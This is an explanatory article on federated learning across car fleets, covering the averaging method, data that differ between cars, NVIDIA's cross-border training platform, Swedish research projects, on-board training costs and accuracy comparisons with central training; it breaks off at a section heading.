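# Federated learning across a vehicle fleet: privacy, faulty and poisoned updates, and safety validation

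## What is federated learning in a fleet of cars?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data stored in many places, without first gathering the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed model. A central server combines the returned models and sends out the result for the next round of training. Engineers at Google devised the method for phones, and McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named it after the "loose federation of participating devices" that does the learning. In a fleet, the clients are cars, or data centres that store recordings from many cars, and the model is usually one that helps a car recognise what is around it.

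### The model and how it learns

A perception model is a neural network that turns the signals from a car's cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, including vehicles, pedestrians, lanes, signs and free road. Much of the research concerns object detection, in which the network names each object and marks its location. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by before adding them together. The three detectors tested in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025), all from the widely used YOLO family, have between 56.9 million and 155 million weights.

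Training needs examples labelled with the right answer. For a detector, the label is typically a box that a person has drawn around each car or pedestrian in an image. Other labels arise naturally from driving. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to predict a car's upcoming path from a single camera image. The label was the path the car then drove, recorded as 17 points from its satellite positioning and motion sensors. Such labels matter more in a federated system than elsewhere, because nobody in the car is labelling the images. McMahan and colleagues counted labels that arise naturally from use among the properties of an ideal federated problem, a property that object detection generally lacks.

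The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For the path predictor, it is the coordinate-by-coordinate distance between the predicted and driven points, averaged over the 17 points, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The gradient gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient for a weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The computer updates all the weights at once using a small batch of examples, then repeats with the next batch.

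### One round

So far this describes any neural network. The federated part is the round, for which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give the usual template. With cars as clients it runs like this:

1. The server selects some of the cars that are available. A phone normally qualifies only when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The nearest equivalent, according to Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks*, is an electric car at a charging station, which has power, a steady connection and an idle computer. A moving car needs its computer for driving.
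2. The server sends these cars the current global model, that is, the shared weights as they stand, and a program for training them.
3. Each car trains its copy on its own data, usually in several passes.
4. Each car returns a model update: either the new weights or the difference between new and old.
5. The server combines the updates into the next global model. It has no further use for the individual updates and can delete them.

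Garg and colleagues ran 30 such rounds with 40 cars. In each round the server picked 10 cars at random, and each of those made three passes over 60 images in batches of 32, or about six small training steps. Every car got new images each round, because a real car may lack the storage to keep all its old recordings. The researchers simulated the cars by dividing a public dataset of European driving scenes among them at random and training on one graphics card. Cherukuri and colleagues also simulated their cars, one after another on a single processor.

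### What the server computes

The aim is one set of weights $w$ that does well on all the cars' examples together. Let car $k$ hold $n_k$ examples, let $n$ be the total over all $K$ cars, and let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss on car $k$'s own examples. McMahan and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_w f(w), \qquad f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

This is just the average loss over every example in the fleet, with the sum split up by car. No single computer can evaluate it, because no single computer has the examples. The server does the next best thing. It lets each participating car lower its own $F_k$ for a while, starting from the current weights $w_t$, and then averages the weights that come back:

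$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k},$$

where the sum, and the total $n$, now cover the cars in that round. This is federated averaging.

Suppose three cars with 600, 300 and 100 images return the values 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 for one of the model's millions of weights. The new global value is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.45. A plain mean would be 0.60, but the weighting pulls the result towards the car with the most images. The result is the same if the cars send changes instead of weights. If the old value was 0.40, the changes are −0.10, +0.20 and +0.50, and the server adds their weighted average of +0.05 to get 0.45.

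If every car takes part and takes a single gradient step on all of its data, the weighted average of the resulting models exactly equals one gradient step on the pooled data. But a network needs many steps, and exchanging weights after each one would be too slow over a mobile connection. Federated averaging therefore lets each car take several steps before it reports. The result is no longer identical to central training, but McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the one-step version.

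If each car takes several training steps before the server averages the models, the average is not guaranteed to be good. For neural networks in general, the average of two good models can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two small networks that learned to read handwritten digits, each from its own 600 images. Their average was useless when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it did better on the full set of digits than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all the cars the same model.

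### Cars that see different roads

It also helped that both networks in the digit experiment learned from random samples of the same collection. Such data are called independent and identically distributed, or IID. When the cars' data are IID, each car's loss $F_k$ is, on average, a fair approximation to the fleet's loss $f$. Driving data are non-IID: a car in northern Sweden records snow and a car in Arizona records desert, so neither has a random sample of the fleet's data. McMahan and colleagues note that $F_k$ can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

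Avent and colleagues sort the ways in which clients can differ, and most of the list carries over to roads.

- The same thing looks different. Their own example is parked cars, which in winter wear snow only in some parts of the United States.
- Some things occur only in some places. Kangaroos are in Australia or in zoos, so a car in Norway will never train on one.
- The same picture calls for a different answer. An empty road seen through the windscreen leads to a path on the left in Britain and on the right in France, which is awkward for a path predictor unless something else in the image gives the country away.
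- Some clients have far more data than others.

The time of day also affects which devices take part. Phones tend to qualify for training at night, so at any given hour the server receives most of its updates from some longitudes and few from others. Cars that train while charging overnight would presumably show the same pattern.

In the example above, suppose the car with 100 images is the only one that met snow. Its training moved the weight to 0.90, but the server set it to 0.45. A single weight means little, but the same arithmetic applies to all of them, so the car that met snow has a tenth of the influence because it supplied a tenth of the images. The random distribution of images that Garg and colleagues used avoids this problem, but they acknowledge that it is not realistic.

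### Cars or data centres as clients

"Federated learning for cars" covers two different arrangements. In cross-device learning, each car is a client and does its own training. In cross-silo learning, each car sends its recordings to a data centre in its own country or company, as usual, and the data centres are the clients. Avent and colleagues compare the two for phones and organisations, and the table adapts their comparison.

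| | Cars as clients | Data centres as clients |
|---|---|---|
| Data on one client | One vehicle's recent driving | Recordings from a country, region or company |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion devices in principle | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any moment, often with a daily rhythm | Almost always |
| Participation | Probably once per training task, without a fixed identity | Can join every round under a known name |
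| Failures | 5% or more drop out in a round | Few |
| Usual bottleneck | Communication | Computation or communication |

*Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) puts vehicles in the same class as phones, as low-powered clients that compute in short bursts. Cars differ somewhat from phones, though, because a manufacturer knows each of its vehicles and can call on the same one again. In the simulation by Garg and colleagues, each car took part seven or eight times on average, which is closer to the right-hand column.

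Where a driver's video is kept depends on whether the clients are cars or data centres. The video stays in the vehicle if the clients are cars, but if they are data centres, as in the chipmaker NVIDIA's platform, the car sends it to a national or company data centre, where it stays. Using data centres is much easier to run, but it does not keep a driver's recordings from the company that operates the data centre.

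### What federated learning is not

Connected cars do two other things that sound similar to federated learning, and an editorial from the chipmaker Intel, *For Self-Driving Cars, There's Big Meaning Behind One Big Number* (Winter, 2017), describes both. The first is central training on selected recordings. A car captures a new driving scenario and sends it to the cloud, where it helps improve the driving software. The fleet collects the data, but all the learning happens in one place, on raw data that has left the car.

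Winter also describes local cars pooling what they notice about traffic or changes in the road. When one car warns others of ice around the bend, the warning applies to one place, is useless the next day, and doesn't change any car's network. A federated update instead changes how the shared model responds to every road from then on, and it contains no message about any particular road.

The meaning of "federated learning" has also begun to change. In 2019 Avent and colleagues defined it as requiring that each client's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024), proposed a definition that drops this requirement and instead asks that clients keep control over their data and over which computations may use it. Google has since built such a system for its Android keyboard. *Toward provably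 private learning from federated data*, by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), explains that phones now upload the training data itself in encrypted form, and protected server hardware decrypts it only for programs on a public list. This may well be better for privacy than the older design, but when a car maker advertises "federated learning", customers can no longer tell from the term alone that their video stays in the car. The vehicle studies by Garg, Cherukuri and Borazjani and their colleagues all use the older sense, in which cars share only model updates.

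### Why anyone would do this with cars

The first reason is usually the volume of sensor data, though the commonly quoted figures deserve some suspicion. The best known, 4 terabytes a day, was an estimate for a future car, not a measurement. Intel's then chief executive, Brian Krzanich, gave it in 2016, and *Intel on the Numbers of Autonomy* lists the rates behind it: 20 to 60 megabytes per second for cameras, 10 to 70 for lidar, and very little for the rest. Winter adds that the "day" is about an hour and a half of driving. That makes about 740 megabytes per second, or roughly ten cameras and two lidars at the top of Krzanich's ranges.

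*HydraSpace*, a 2020 paper by Wang, Liu and Shi, gives a larger figure of 20 to 40 terabytes a day, taken from another source. The same passage lists camera and lidar rates using Krzanich's numbers, but in megabits rather than megabytes, which makes the rates eight times smaller. These rates are inconsistent with the daily total, because about thirty cameras would have to run day and night at 60 megabits per second to produce even 20 terabytes. Cherukuri and colleagues repeat both the total and the rates.

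At least one study has measured how much data a car records. *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports 166.9 megabytes per second from a Lincoln sedan with seven cameras and three lidars. The paper converts this to 14.4 terabytes per day for a car that runs for 24 hours. *AVS* (Wang, He and Shi, 2025) gives "14 TB per day" in its abstract as an example of what autonomous vehicles generate, but doesn't mention the 24-hour condition. Over Intel's hour and a half of driving, the Lincoln would record 0.9 terabytes. Its cameras took only five pictures a second, however, and at thirty they alone would produce about 2.6 terabytes in the same time. One to a few terabytes of raw data per day of ordinary use therefore seems a fair figure for a heavily equipped car, and no measurement cited here supports 20 to 40.

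Uploading the Lincoln's 0.9 terabytes would take ten days at 1 megabyte per second, the fastest upload speed McMahan and colleagues assumed for a phone. An update for the smallest of the three YOLO detectors is about 228 megabytes, at four bytes per weight, and would take four minutes at the same speed.

This comparison overstates the saving from federated learning, because nobody proposes to upload everything; engineers would upload selected clips. One 228-megabyte update is as large as 1.4 seconds of the Lincoln's raw output, and 30 updates are as large as about 41 seconds. If the engineers want a few short, compressed clips of rare scenes from each car, uploading them may well be cheaper than taking part in training. Federated learning reduces uploads when the useful material is spread thinly over many hours of driving, or when the updates can be made small. For very large models, Borazjani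 and colleagues suggest that the car train and send only a small added module and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Central storage also costs money, as Garg and colleagues point out, and a federated system needs less of it.

Privacy is the second reason. Recordings from a car show where someone lives, when they leave, and who was on the pavement. An update can never contain more information about those recordings than the recordings themselves, and McMahan and colleagues expect it generally to contain much less, though they do not claim it contains none. European data-protection law gives manufacturers another reason to use federated learning, and Garg and colleagues mention it as a difficulty for central storage.

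Avent and colleagues note that even a single company may be unable to bring together its data from different regions. This is probably the main reason to use federated learning with data centres as clients, since a company that could lawfully copy its German, Chinese and American recordings to one site would find it simpler to train there. Federated learning lets the company send model weights across borders while the video stays in its original region.

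### Training a model does not install it

Every round ends with a new global model, which cars download at the start of the next round. They need not drive with it. Each car trains its downloaded copy, returns the update and can then delete the copy. The perception model the car drives with is separate software and stays unchanged. Avent and colleagues stress that on phones, models in training make no live predictions for the user, because one badly chosen training setting can produce a model that predicts badly. A typical phone model goes through 500 to 10,000 rounds, and users see none of the intermediate versions.

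After training, engineers score the finished models, either on their own test data or by sending them to clients that took no part in training, and pick a good one. This release candidate then goes through whatever launch process the product's owner uses, such as manual checks, a trial on some devices against the old model, and a gradual rollout that can be reversed. Avent and colleagues observe that this process is usually the same whether the training was federated or central.

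A global model can therefore go wrong in round 12 and recover by round 20 without ever controlling a car's brakes. Even if training is fast, new models don't have to be installed quickly. Winter disagreed in 2017, writing that updated driving models "must be pushed to the cars immediately once available".

The averaging formula does not enforce the separation between training and use. Engineers have to build it, and they can leave it out. Borazjani and colleagues sketch an assistant for drivers in which the copy of the model that the car has just fine-tuned also interprets a photograph of a warning light and recommends what to do. A wrong answer about a warning light may lead to a trip to the garage. If a car did the same with the network that detects pedestrians, each round would change how it drives before anyone had tested the result.

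## Who uses it today, and what does a car need to take part?

NVIDIA regularly uses federated learning to train driving models, but the clients are training systems rather than cars. In Sweden, a group of companies and research institutes wants to move the training into the vehicles, but that work is still at the research stage.

### NVIDIA's cross-border platform

NVIDIA records driving in several countries, and data-protection laws in China, the European Union, Korea and elsewhere restrict which data it may move across borders. Training a separate model for each country would mean getting regulatory approval for each one. *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, an undated company post, describes the platform NVIDIA built instead, which trains global models on recordings that stay in the countries where they were made.

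The platform has two clients, which run on different machine-learning training systems, and one server, which runs on Amazon's cloud in Japan, with another in Hong Kong for development. FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source framework for federated learning, connects them. Many teams at NVIDIA already depended on the existing training system, so the engineers did not change it. It trains a model and then passes the weights, as a file or over a network connection, to a FLARE client that exchanges them with the server.

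The server uses cyclic weight transfer instead of federated averaging. The clients take turns, with one training the model and returning it to the server before the other continues from there. NVIDIA chose this to prevent "gradient conflicts", which presumably means two clients' data changing the same weight in opposite directions.

Rotation makes the final model lean towards whichever client trained last, although the lean shrinks if each turn changes the weights less. Suppose a certain weight fits client A's data best at 0.20 and client B's data best at 0.80, and each turn of training moves the weight halfway to that client's best value. From a start of 0.40, A moves the weight to 0.30 and B then moves it to 0.55. As the rotation continues, the weight ends up alternating between 0.40 after A's turn and 0.60 after B's, whereas averaging two equally large clients would settle at 0.50. NVIDIA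 describes rotation as its initial approach, so it may not be permanent.

NVIDIA says the training platform has been in production for over a year and has grown from 2 data scientists to about 30. They have trained and released about a dozen models. One detects traffic lights, signs, road markings and crosswalks, another predicts obstacles from radar, and a third detects whether other vehicles' doors are open and their lamps lit. NVIDIA does not name any car that drives with these models.

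NVIDIA also writes that most of the models match or beat locally trained ones, which suggests that some do worse, but it publishes no figures. In its one example, the model trained only in the United States recognised a road sign as a whole, while the federated model also read the two numbers on it, 80 and 12. That is a real gain if it holds generally, but a single picture cannot establish that. A model trained in one country is also a fairly weak baseline, because its training data covers less of the world. A model trained centrally on all the recordings would be a stronger baseline, but the laws that led NVIDIA to build the platform make that comparison difficult to run.

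A single global model is useful to NVIDIA even if it only matches each country's own model, because it saves the company many approvals. NVIDIA concedes that global training may not improve overall scores much, but hopes it will help the model better handle situations that are rare or absent in some countries.

Most of the trouble NVIDIA reports came from networks and file formats. Some of the training data sit in a private data centre managed by another organisation, where every configuration change needed several approvals. The engineers avoided some of this by putting the server on a public cloud and sending the traffic through the port that ordinary secure websites use. Models also grew in transit because the software converted them from one numerical format to another and back, which undid their compression. One 200-megabyte model became much larger this way before the engineers removed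 the unnecessary conversions.

The worst fault took longer to find. During training runs that last days or weeks, a client's job sometimes died for no visible reason while the server waited indefinitely for it to return. Judging by the logs, the cause was network outages of 5 to 10 minutes. The FLARE developers added a way to recover and resume after an outage, and NVIDIA reports no unexplained failures since. Outages this short could stop a run even between professionally managed data centres, so a system for cars, which drive through tunnels and park in underground garages, has to treat lost connections as routine.

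### The Swedish projects

Most of the Swedish work involves Zenseact, a Gothenburg company that develops software for driver assistance and autonomous driving. WASP (2021), a Swedish research programme, proposed a student project with Zenseact on combining statistical models of traffic from several clients. The students were to find out how to evaluate a method of combining models and how to keep rare traffic behaviour from being lost in the combined model. A later thesis at Zenseact studied training with few or no human-labelled images. The thesis partly inspired a larger project, according to AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*.

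That project, Federated Fleet Learning, began in January 2023 with Zenseact, Volvo Cars and AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funds it. According to Vinnova's *Federated Fleet Learning*, the aim is for vehicles to train models on board and send the improvements to a central server or directly to one another. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* explains that the project uses Zenseact's and Volvo's development fleet, so the cars are not customers' cars. One intended product is a list of computing and storage requirements for the next generation of vehicles "to make edge learning possible" (edge learning means training on the device that collected the data). The partners evidently did not assume that current vehicles would be adequate. Both descriptions list aims but no results.

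DREAM followed in September 2025, under the research institute RISE, with Zenseact, AI Sweden and Scaleout, the company behind the FEDn software. Vinnova's *DREAM* (2025) sets out three lines of research:

- Self-supervised learning reduces the need for labels. As Scaleout explains it, a network first learns useful visual features from unlabelled images, and engineers then train it for a particular task on labelled ones.
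- Knowledge distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, which may help when a new car has different sensors or a different computer.
- Better communication methods, such as compression, make the exchange of updates cheaper.

The partners also plan to collect a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles. According to RISE's *DREAM*, they will share it among themselves first and hope to publish it eventually.

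In June 2026, the Swedish organisations RISE and Zenseact began DART2, a one-year project with NVIDIA's FLARE team. Vinnova's *DART2* (2026) refers to training across vehicle fleets, but the planned experiments are cross-silo, and RISE's *DART* describes training across several organisations. DART2 is therefore closer to what NVIDIA already does than to learning inside cars.

RISE and Zenseact have also written a research paper on both problems, on-board training and changing hardware. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* introduces the paper with three questions: how cars can detect obstacles and other road users with cameras, how they can train together without sending images to a data centre, and how knowledge can pass from one generation of cars to the next. Zenseact's public driving dataset is well suited to studying these questions. Flower, which makes another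 federated learning framework, says the dataset comes from two years of driving in 14 European countries. RISE planned to use the dataset in a master's project on the third question. RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models* invited applications for the project until the end of August 2026.

The dates and grants in the table come from Vinnova, and the total budgets come from the partners. The table also includes a fourth project, on learning from data streams, which is relevant to what a car can store.

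| Project | Period | Vinnova's grant (SEK) | Stated total (SEK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Fleet Learning | January 2023 to June 2026 | 5,462,500 | 5,462,500 |
| Federated learning for data streams | June 2025 to May 2027 | 3,870,228 | 7,755,771 |
| DREAM | September 2025 to August 2027 | 7,910,500 | 15.8 million |
| DART2 | June 2026 to June 2027 | 999,763 | 1 million |

The total given for Federated Fleet Learning is probably just the grant, since Vinnova pays only about half the cost of DREAM and of the data-streams project. AI Sweden also says the project ends in March 2026, three months before Vinnova's date. The four grants total SEK 18.2 million, less than 2 million euros. That pays for research and prototypes but is unlikely to put a training system into production cars.

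Keeping recordings local does not remove every legal obstacle. AI Sweden's *Bird footage to speed up R&D in autonomous vehicles* reports that Zenseact faces regulatory hurdles when it moves raw data or untrained models across borders within its own organisation. This affects federated learning because a model has to be sent out before it can be trained. Zenseact also cannot freely share its driving data with outside partners, so for joint research it used video of seabirds nesting on the cliffs of a Baltic island, which posed similar technical problems without the legal ones.

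### Do customers' cars train models?

None of these projects documents a carmaker training a perception model on board customers' cars. AI Sweden (2022) described Zenseact's work on labelling sensor data automatically inside the car, so that Zenseact could use data from customers' vehicles as well as its own development fleet. Such labelling is only a preparation for training on board.

Customers' Volvos now share hazard warnings. The EX60, EX90 and ES90 detect large animals by the road, pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks, then upload the location so that other Volvos can warn drivers heading there. This is the exchange of traffic information that Winter described in 2017, and it does not involve sending model updates. It does show that the hardware is improving, since Volvo's head of safety attributed the feature to much greater computing power than in earlier generations, according to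 Minfin's *Новые Volvo будут обмениваться предупреждениями об опасности на дороге* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a report in the magazine *Autocar*. She also spoke of training software models on the company's data, but did not say that the cars do the training.

Toyota has at least considered using federated learning in cars. Its software company, Woven by Toyota, applied for a US patent on it in December 2022. IP Author's *System and Method for Federated Learning for Automotive Application* records that the examiner had issued a "final rejection" by April 2026. An applicant can still contest such a rejection, but even a granted patent would be evidence that Toyota is interested in the technology rather than that it uses it.

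### What on-board training needs

A car that can run a perception model may not be able to train one. Running the model means passing each image through the network once, but training also requires the computer to work backwards through the network to find the gradient, usually several times for each image.

In *FedADAS*, Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues (2026) timed such training on two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson AGX Orin and the weaker Jetson Nano. Their models look for yawns on the driver's face, an easier task than finding pedestrians, but two of them are YOLO detectors like those in the road studies. One pass over the training images took the 5-megabyte detector 41 minutes on the Orin and 86 on the Nano. The 114-megabyte detector took about 5 hours on the Orin and 13 on the Nano. Three passes with the larger detector, the number Garg and colleagues used in each round, would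 take the Orin more than 15 hours. A car that trained on only 60 images per round, as in their simulation, would presumably finish far sooner. The choice of model matters just as much. A 0.6-megabyte network that only decides between "yawn" and "no yawn" needed 6 minutes per pass on the Orin.

A car's computer can have enough time to train a model but too little memory. Running a model takes four bytes of memory per weight. Training also requires a gradient for every weight, and the common training rule Adam, which Mujtaba and colleagues used, keeps two more numbers per weight, bringing the total to 16 bytes. For the smallest detector in the study by Cherukuri and colleagues, the requirement rises from 228 to 910 megabytes. The computer must also store the intermediate results of the network's layers for each image in the batch, because it needs them to calculate the gradient. On the Nano,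 Mujtaba and colleagues had to cut the large detector's batch to two images.

The energy needed is modest for an electric car. If a computer drew 60 watts for a 5-hour training pass, it would use about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, less than half a percent of a 70-kilowatt-hour battery. In a parked petrol car, the same pass would use around 40% of the charge in a 60-amp-hour starter battery. The battery drain is another reason to train while an electric car is plugged in.

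Storage is a harder problem, because the Lincoln that Wang, He and colleagues measured would fill about 600 gigabytes in an hour. A car therefore has to choose which frames to keep until it next has time to train. Most federated learning methods assume that each client has a stored dataset and can go over it repeatedly. AI Sweden's *Continuous, active Federated Learning for data streams* argues that this assumption fails in cars, and the project is looking for methods that learn from the stream as it arrives. The car would pick out the most informative moments, a technique called active learning, and would not need to store its recordings long term. Vinnova's *Continuous, Active Federated Learning for Data Streams* adds that stored footage can leak, and AI Sweden points out that a car may have filmed a military site or someone's private property. But a model that trains on each moment only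 once has less chance to learn from it, and small models that learn continuously may forget what they learned earlier, which the project has set out to measure.

A server that averages updates from many cars can leave out a car that fails to report, so a lost connection need not stop the fleet's training. With NVIDIA's rotation, one client that stopped responding held up the training for all of them, so the scheme would be a poor fit for a fleet of cars even with the fix for short outages.

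Cars of different model years are hard to train together because federated averaging combines each weight with the same weight in every other copy, so all the cars need the same network. A ten-year-old car may be unable to run the network that suits a new one, and a network built for three cameras does not fit a car with seven. The manufacturer could limit every car to a network the oldest can run, or run a separate federation for each generation and lose much of the benefit of a large fleet.

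Distillation offers a way around this. In the version that Mujtaba and colleagues developed, every car may have a different network, and the cars exchange answers instead of weights. Each car first trains on its own data. The server then picks some images from a collection that all the cars hold, and each car returns its model's answers for them. For an image $x$, the server averages the answers of the $N$ cars:

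$$\bar{y}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{M_i(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $M_i(x)$ stands for the raw scores that car $i$'s model gives to the possible answers, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities less extreme. With scores of 4 for "yawn" and 0 for "no yawn", the model's probability of a yawn is 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 4. If a second car's probability at that temperature is 0.55, the average is 0.64, and both cars then train their models toward 0.64 on that image. This lets an old car with a small network learn from a new car with a large one.

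The method depends on the shared images, but *FedADAS* gives two conflicting sources for them. In the text, the server assembles them from public datasets and controlled test drives. In the algorithm, each car begins by sending the server a sample of its own data, which for this task means pictures of the driver's face. A manufacturer would have to follow the text to preserve the privacy that is one reason for using federated learning.

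Mujtaba and colleagues expect the exchange of answers to work for perception tasks with more than two classes. Yawn probabilities are easy to average, but in object detection the server must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. For example, one detector may find four pedestrians in an image and another five, in slightly different places.

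## How accurate is a model trained on cars that see different roads?

A federated detector tends to be less accurate than one trained centrally on the same data for the same number of passes. The gap was about five points out of 100 in one comparison and far larger in another, where each client saw only one kind of light and weather.

### Why averaging can miss the best model

Suppose, as in the example of NVIDIA's rotation, that a weight fits client A's data best at 0.20 and client B's at 0.80. If each client trains until it reaches its own best value, the server's average is 0.50. This value minimizes the average loss only if the two losses rise equally fast on either side of their best values. Suppose A's loss is $4(w-0.2)^2$ and B's is $(w-0.8)^2$, so the same deviation raises A's loss four times as much. The average loss is then lowest at 0.32, where it is 0.144, compared with 0.225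 at 0.50. More rounds do not help, because both clients start from 0.50 and return to 0.20 and 0.80, which the server again averages to 0.50.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift. They proved that it slows training even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data for each step, so random sampling of clients or images is not the only cause. Smaller training steps reduce the drift but require more rounds.

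If A and B each took one small step before every average, repeated rounds would lead to 0.32. The drift comes from training for longer between averages, which also reduces communication. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which more local updates can take the clients further from the path that training on the pooled data would follow.

### How detectors are scored

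The usual score for object detection is mean average precision (mAP). Calculating it starts with checking whether each predicted box is in the right place, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67, which counts as a correct detection at the common threshold of 0.5.

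Quéméneur and Cherkaoui (2024), in *FedPylot*, set out the remaining steps. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a street has ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall 0.60. The detector gives each box a confidence, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. The average precision (AP) for a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall. At an IoU threshold $t$, the mAP is the mean over all $N$ classes:

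$$\mathrm{mAP}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{AP}_t^k.$$

Some papers use only a threshold of 0.5, while others average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower scores. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. The mean also gives trams as much weight as cars, even when trams are rare. A one-point drop cannot be converted into a number of missed pedestrians.

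### Central and federated training compared

In September 2025, Cherukuri and colleagues compared central and federated training for three YOLO detectors and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. They used three public driving datasets: KITTI, which has little variety, and the more diverse BDD100K and nuScenes. The table gives their results for YOLOv8, the best of the three YOLO models, alongside Quéméneur and Cherkaoui's results for YOLOv7. A pass is one use of all the training data.

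| Study and data | Clients | Passes, central | Passes, federated | Central mAP | Federated mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherukuri and colleagues, KITTI | 4 | 10 | 30 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Cherukuri and colleagues, BDD100K | 8 | 10 | 30 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Cherukuri and colleagues, nuScenes | 4 | 10 | 30 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, KITTI | 5 | 150 | 150 | 73.7 | 68.3 |
| Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, nuImages, 10 classes | 10 | 150 | 150 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
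| Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, nuImages, 23 classes | 10 | 150 | 150 | 33.2 | 28.3 |

Cherukuri and colleagues conclude that federated training can match or beat central training. Their experiment does not really support this, because the federated models made three times as many passes over the data as the centrally trained ones. The federated version of Deformable DETR also made more passes, 90 against 50, and scored 74.7 on KITTI against 68.1 for the central version. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

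Quéméneur and Cherkaoui gave central and federated training 150 passes each, and the federated model scored about five points lower each time. *FedE2E* (2026) likewise reports that a federated driving model scored 7.45 points below its central reference on a simulated driving test.

Quéméneur and Cherkaoui distributed the KITTI images at random, so the clients' data barely differed, and part of the gap between federated and central training must come from the federated procedure itself. Local training settings mattered a lot. The federated KITTI model scored only 59.5 with a fixed step size, but 68.3 with a varying step size and momentum (which carries over part of the previous step). Federated models still scored below central ones, by 7% on KITTI, 10% on nuImages with 10 classes and 15% on nuImages with 23. Accuracy seems to drop most for the rare classes.

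Both studies had the server wait for all its clients before averaging. Cherukuri and colleagues also tried merging each update as it arrived, which would suit cars with unreliable connections. With this method, YOLOv8 scored 45.7 on BDD100K instead of 61.5, which the researchers attribute to faster clients having too much influence on the model.

### Night, snow and missing clients

Cherukuri and colleagues trained some clients only on daytime images and others only on night images. YOLOv5 trained by day scored 57.2 by day and 48.8 at night. This looks like a failure to generalise, but the same detector trained at night scored only 50.5 there. Most of the drop therefore reflects the difficulty of night images. Deformable DETR depended more on matching light: at night, the version trained by day scored 42.4 and the version trained at night 49.8. (For some detectors, the paper's text and table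 disagree, by up to 2.6 points.)

In snow, a YOLOv8 model trained only on snow scored 63.6, while one trained on all weather conditions scored 57.9. In rain, the rain-only model and the mixed model both scored about 59. So including snow in the training data was not enough for the mixed model to match the snow-only one, which matters for a manufacturer that wants one model for every region.

The dropout experiment mostly measured the effect of losing data. Client 1 held half of the labelled objects in BDD100K, and leaving it out gave an mAP of 58.6, compared with 60.7 without the smallest client. Without clients 1 and 2, which together held three quarters of the objects, mAP fell to 47.8. The clients differed greatly in size but had similar mixes of objects, so the experiment does not show what happens when the only car with snow images drops out.

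Having many cars does not make up for having little data in each. When Cherukuri and colleagues divided KITTI evenly among 60 clients, the mAP was 69.7. It rose to 88.1 when they gave each client five overlapping portions instead of one. Each client then also took about five times as many training steps per round, so the extra data may not fully explain the gain.

All of this ran on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor that drew 325 to 375 watts while training the YOLO models, so the training times and power figures are weak evidence of how a car's own computer would perform. At the standard setting, with images 640 pixels wide and 32 images in a batch, YOLOv8 needed 23 gibibytes of memory. Deformable DETR needed 93 gibibytes on KITTI. A car could save memory by shrinking the images, but at 320 pixels YOLOv8 scored only 41.2 on BDD100K. Using smaller batches worked much better. With four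 images per batch at 960 pixels, YOLOv8 needed 8 gibibytes and scored 62.9, slightly above its score at the standard setting, but training took over two and a half times as long.

Haji Seyed Hossein, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Argos*, studied traffic signs using 20 simulated clients on one graphics card. They divided a dataset of over 19,000 images and 76 kinds of sign so that different clients had different kinds. After eight rounds, accuracy was about 55% when two clients took part in each round, 62% with ten and 83% with all twenty. This is roughly what one would expect if a round with two clients leaves out most kinds of sign. Accuracy also rose from 38% with one pass of local training per round to 66.7% with ten, but only to 67.0% with twenty.

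The Argos scores are much more lenient than mAP at the usual threshold, because a predicted box needed an IoU of only 0.1 to count as correct. Two square boxes of the same size pass that test even if one is shifted sideways by four fifths of its width. The paper claims to match or surpass central training, but its experiments include no centrally trained model for comparison.

### When each client sees only one kind of road

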